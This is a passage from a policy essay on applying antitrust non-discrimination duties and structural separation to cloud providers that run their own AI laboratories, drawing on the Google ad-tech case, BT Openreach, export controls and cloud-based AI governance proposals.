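Belfield's *Compute and Antitrust* (2023) argues that compute suits regulation better than data or talent do, because it consists of physical equipment that officials can count. The Open Markets Institute wants providers to report how many chips of each type they have and the average capacity customers use and reserve each month. Counting helps, but it isn't enough, because two customers with the same number of chips can get very different service.

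The type of chip matters most. An owner with 100,000 new accelerators and 100,000 old ones that are a third as fast could give outsiders all the old ones. They would then have half the chips but only a quarter of the computing capacity. An inspector would need to know which generation of chip each customer received, and how long after the owner's laboratory got it.

Network speed is less visible. If a training job takes 100 hours and the accelerators spend 20 of them exchanging data, halving the network speed stretches the job to 120 hours on the same chips. An inspector could catch this by running a standard test job on both the laboratory's cluster and the rival's.

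The inspector would check waiting times by comparing the date of each request with the date of delivery, among orders of similar size. However, the company's own laboratory may never place an order, because managers assign its chips in an annual plan. British telephone regulation dealt with a similar problem. Since 2006 Openreach, the part of BT that runs the lines, has had to supply many of its products to BT's own retail business through the same systems, at the same prices and with the same delivery times as it offers competitors. A regulator could likewise require a cloud company's laboratory to order through the system that outsiders use. Openreach still needed supervision, and in 2017 the regulator fined BT £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced the compensation it owed other companies for installing high-speed lines late.

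Outages are easy to count but harder to interpret, because machines in large clusters fail all the time. An inspector would therefore compare how many hours each customer loses and how quickly the owner replaces broken machines. If the owner always gives spare servers to its own laboratory first, a rival may lose more time than the laboratory even if it has no more breakdowns.

Besanson and Celani, who propose audits of AI services that run trained models, point out that an owner's app may respond faster than a rival's for legitimate reasons, such as sitting in the same building as the model or sharing stored results with it. Their audits would compare customers in the same region, with the same type of contract and the same kind of request, and investigate only the gap that remains. If the owner's app answers in 120 milliseconds and a rival's in 200, and distance explains 60 milliseconds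 of the difference, the owner would have to justify the other 20. They prefer regular audits, with temporary orders when an audit finds discrimination, to lawsuits that can last a decade.

### Internal systems that outsiders can't easily use

Equal treatment is hard to define if the owner's teams use systems it has never sold. Google has made this point in a case about advertising. In April 2025 a federal court in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised two kinds of software, an exchange where websites auction advertising space (AdX) and the program websites use to manage that space (DFP). The government wanted Google to sell AdX.

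Computer Weekly's *Options for Google as DoJ seeks divestiture* reports that Google replied that its infrastructure is unique to its internal products and that no other software works the same way. In a court brief, Google (2025) said its ad exchange, AdX, relies on over 100 million lines of in-house code and would take at least five years to move. Google's public cloud customers have no access to that internal infrastructure, and Google described public clouds in general as slower, more expensive and less capable.

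Google was trying to avoid a sale, and the US Department of Justice (2025) cited internal documents from before the first trial in which Google employees treated a sale as feasible. Google answers that those documents described a simpler deal, in which the buyer would get customer contracts, patent licences and source code that wouldn't run without Google's systems. But if Google is right, its argument would be awkward under a non-discrimination duty, because an outside customer and an internal team would be getting different services even on identical chips.

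The problem is smaller for accelerators than for advertising software, because a large AI developer usually brings its own training programs and mainly needs chips, a fast network and storage. Google already rents TPUs to Anthropic on a very large scale, so it can evidently make them usable by outsiders. A regulator could require equal access to the equipment and leave the owner's in-house software alone. The owner's AI laboratory would keep some advantage, but it would come from software the owner built itself.

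### When an owner may refuse

Railways and telephone companies with a duty to serve could still turn away some customers, such as those who wouldn't pay. For accelerators, the clearest exception is a customer the law forbids the owner to serve. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries, and a company that can't buy the chips may try to rent them. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Ramzanali's draft bill, which also contains the non-discrimination duty, would order the department to put this rule into force within 90 days, but without a requirement to report the training of large AI models. Civil-society groups had criticised that requirement as unworkable and not based on proven risks.

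The duty to obey export controls and the duty not to discriminate can conflict when a customer's status is unclear. For example, if a cloud company serves a developer in Singapore with a large Chinese investor, it risks a penalty for breaking export controls, and if it refuses, it risks a penalty for discrimination. Today only the first risk exists, so a cautious company refuses. Lawmakers who added the second would need to let the company ask the export authority for a ruling and protect it from both penalties if it followed that ruling.

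*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies help governments regulate the most powerful AI systems. They would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, check customers' identities and activities, and in some cases limit or cut off customers who break the rules. A provider can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the work has taken. It would need access to the customer's code and data to see what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

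This plan would give a hyperscaler a reason to monitor its competitors and respectable grounds for refusing to serve them. A cloud company that knows when a rival began training and on how many chips can guess when the rival's next model will appear. The checks would apply only to customers whose work costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Heim and colleagues therefore expect only a limited effect on competition, but these are the customers that compete with the hyperscalers' own laboratories. Even the start-up's 10,000 accelerators would cost $158 million a year at the lowest price in the example.

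The conflict looks manageable if someone other than the owner makes the final decision. The owner could refuse access only on grounds it had published in advance, as Ramzanali's bill already requires to some extent, and a public authority could review each refusal within days. The owner's own laboratory would have to pass the same checks. For example, an owner that turned away a rival for skipping a safety test would have to show that its own laboratory had run one. Heim and colleagues likewise say that an AI company shouldn't escape the rules by classing its computing as internal.

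Security is a better reason for refusing access to a company's internal capacity than to its public cloud. A laboratory's cluster may hold the files for its unreleased models, and an outside customer renting part of the cluster might break into the rest and steal them. The owner could move the customer's work to separate machines, at some cost, so a regulator would want to know why that wasn't enough before accepting a refusal.

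### How separation would work

Structural separation would make much of this supervision unnecessary, because a cloud company without an AI laboratory would have none of its own to favour. The US Department of Justice made the same argument for making Google sell AdX, its ad exchange. It said Google could discriminate in so many hidden ways that policing its conduct would take the court to what the Supreme Court has called "the practical limits of judicial administration". All but one of the witnesses from other companies testified that competition wouldn't recover if Google kept its advertising software.

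On 2 September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell part of its ads business, according to Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026). Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, writes that the judge considered a break-up too complex, thought rules on conduct would achieve the same thing, and criticised the government for not having a buyer ready. Google must instead let other exchanges work with DFP as AdX does. A monitor and a technical committee will supervise Google for six years, instead of the fifteen the government requested. Montoya calls the rules a good first step but objects that the judge rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation. The European Commission, however, holds that only a partial sale would fix the same conduct, according to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad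 exchange*.

Lawmakers who wanted to split up cloud companies would have to decide how to divide them. Ramzanali would separate rented computing from AI or software products and ban shared directors and staff, which would make it harder to pass on confidential information about customers. Belfield mentions splitting one cloud provider into two with similar amounts of computing capacity. Customers would gain another supplier, but if each new company kept an AI laboratory, it would still have a reason to favour its own laboratory over rivals.

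Ramzanali's twelve-month deadline looks short compared with the migrations described in Google's brief. Google needed seven years to move DoubleClick, an advertising company it had bought, onto its own infrastructure, and LinkedIn gave up moving to Microsoft's public cloud after four years. But separation needn't involve moving anything, because DeepMind's models could stay on the same TPUs while the ownership changed, and DeepMind would start paying rent. It would be harder to decide who would own the systems that DeepMind and the cloud business share with Google's search and advertising businesses.

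Preventing a merger is easier than breaking up a company. When the chip maker Nvidia tried to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, it promised to keep Arm neutral. The Commission found the promise inadequate and opened an in-depth investigation, and Nvidia later dropped the deal. Neither company had to separate any shared systems, whereas Google would have to if it were broken up.

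The main drawback of separation is the loss of joint design. Google's engineers can plan a chip, the network around it and the model that will run on it together, and can fix a problem in whichever part is cheapest to change. If this saves 15 cents an hour on a million accelerators, it is worth about $1.3 billion a year, and customers of the separated companies might pay some of that. Independent companies can also cooperate by contract. Anthropic has worked with Amazon's engineers on the design of Trainium chips, although Amazon owns only a minority of its shares. But a developer that helps to design a chip will usually want something in return, such as the first chips off the production line, and the regulator would then again have to check who waits and for how long.
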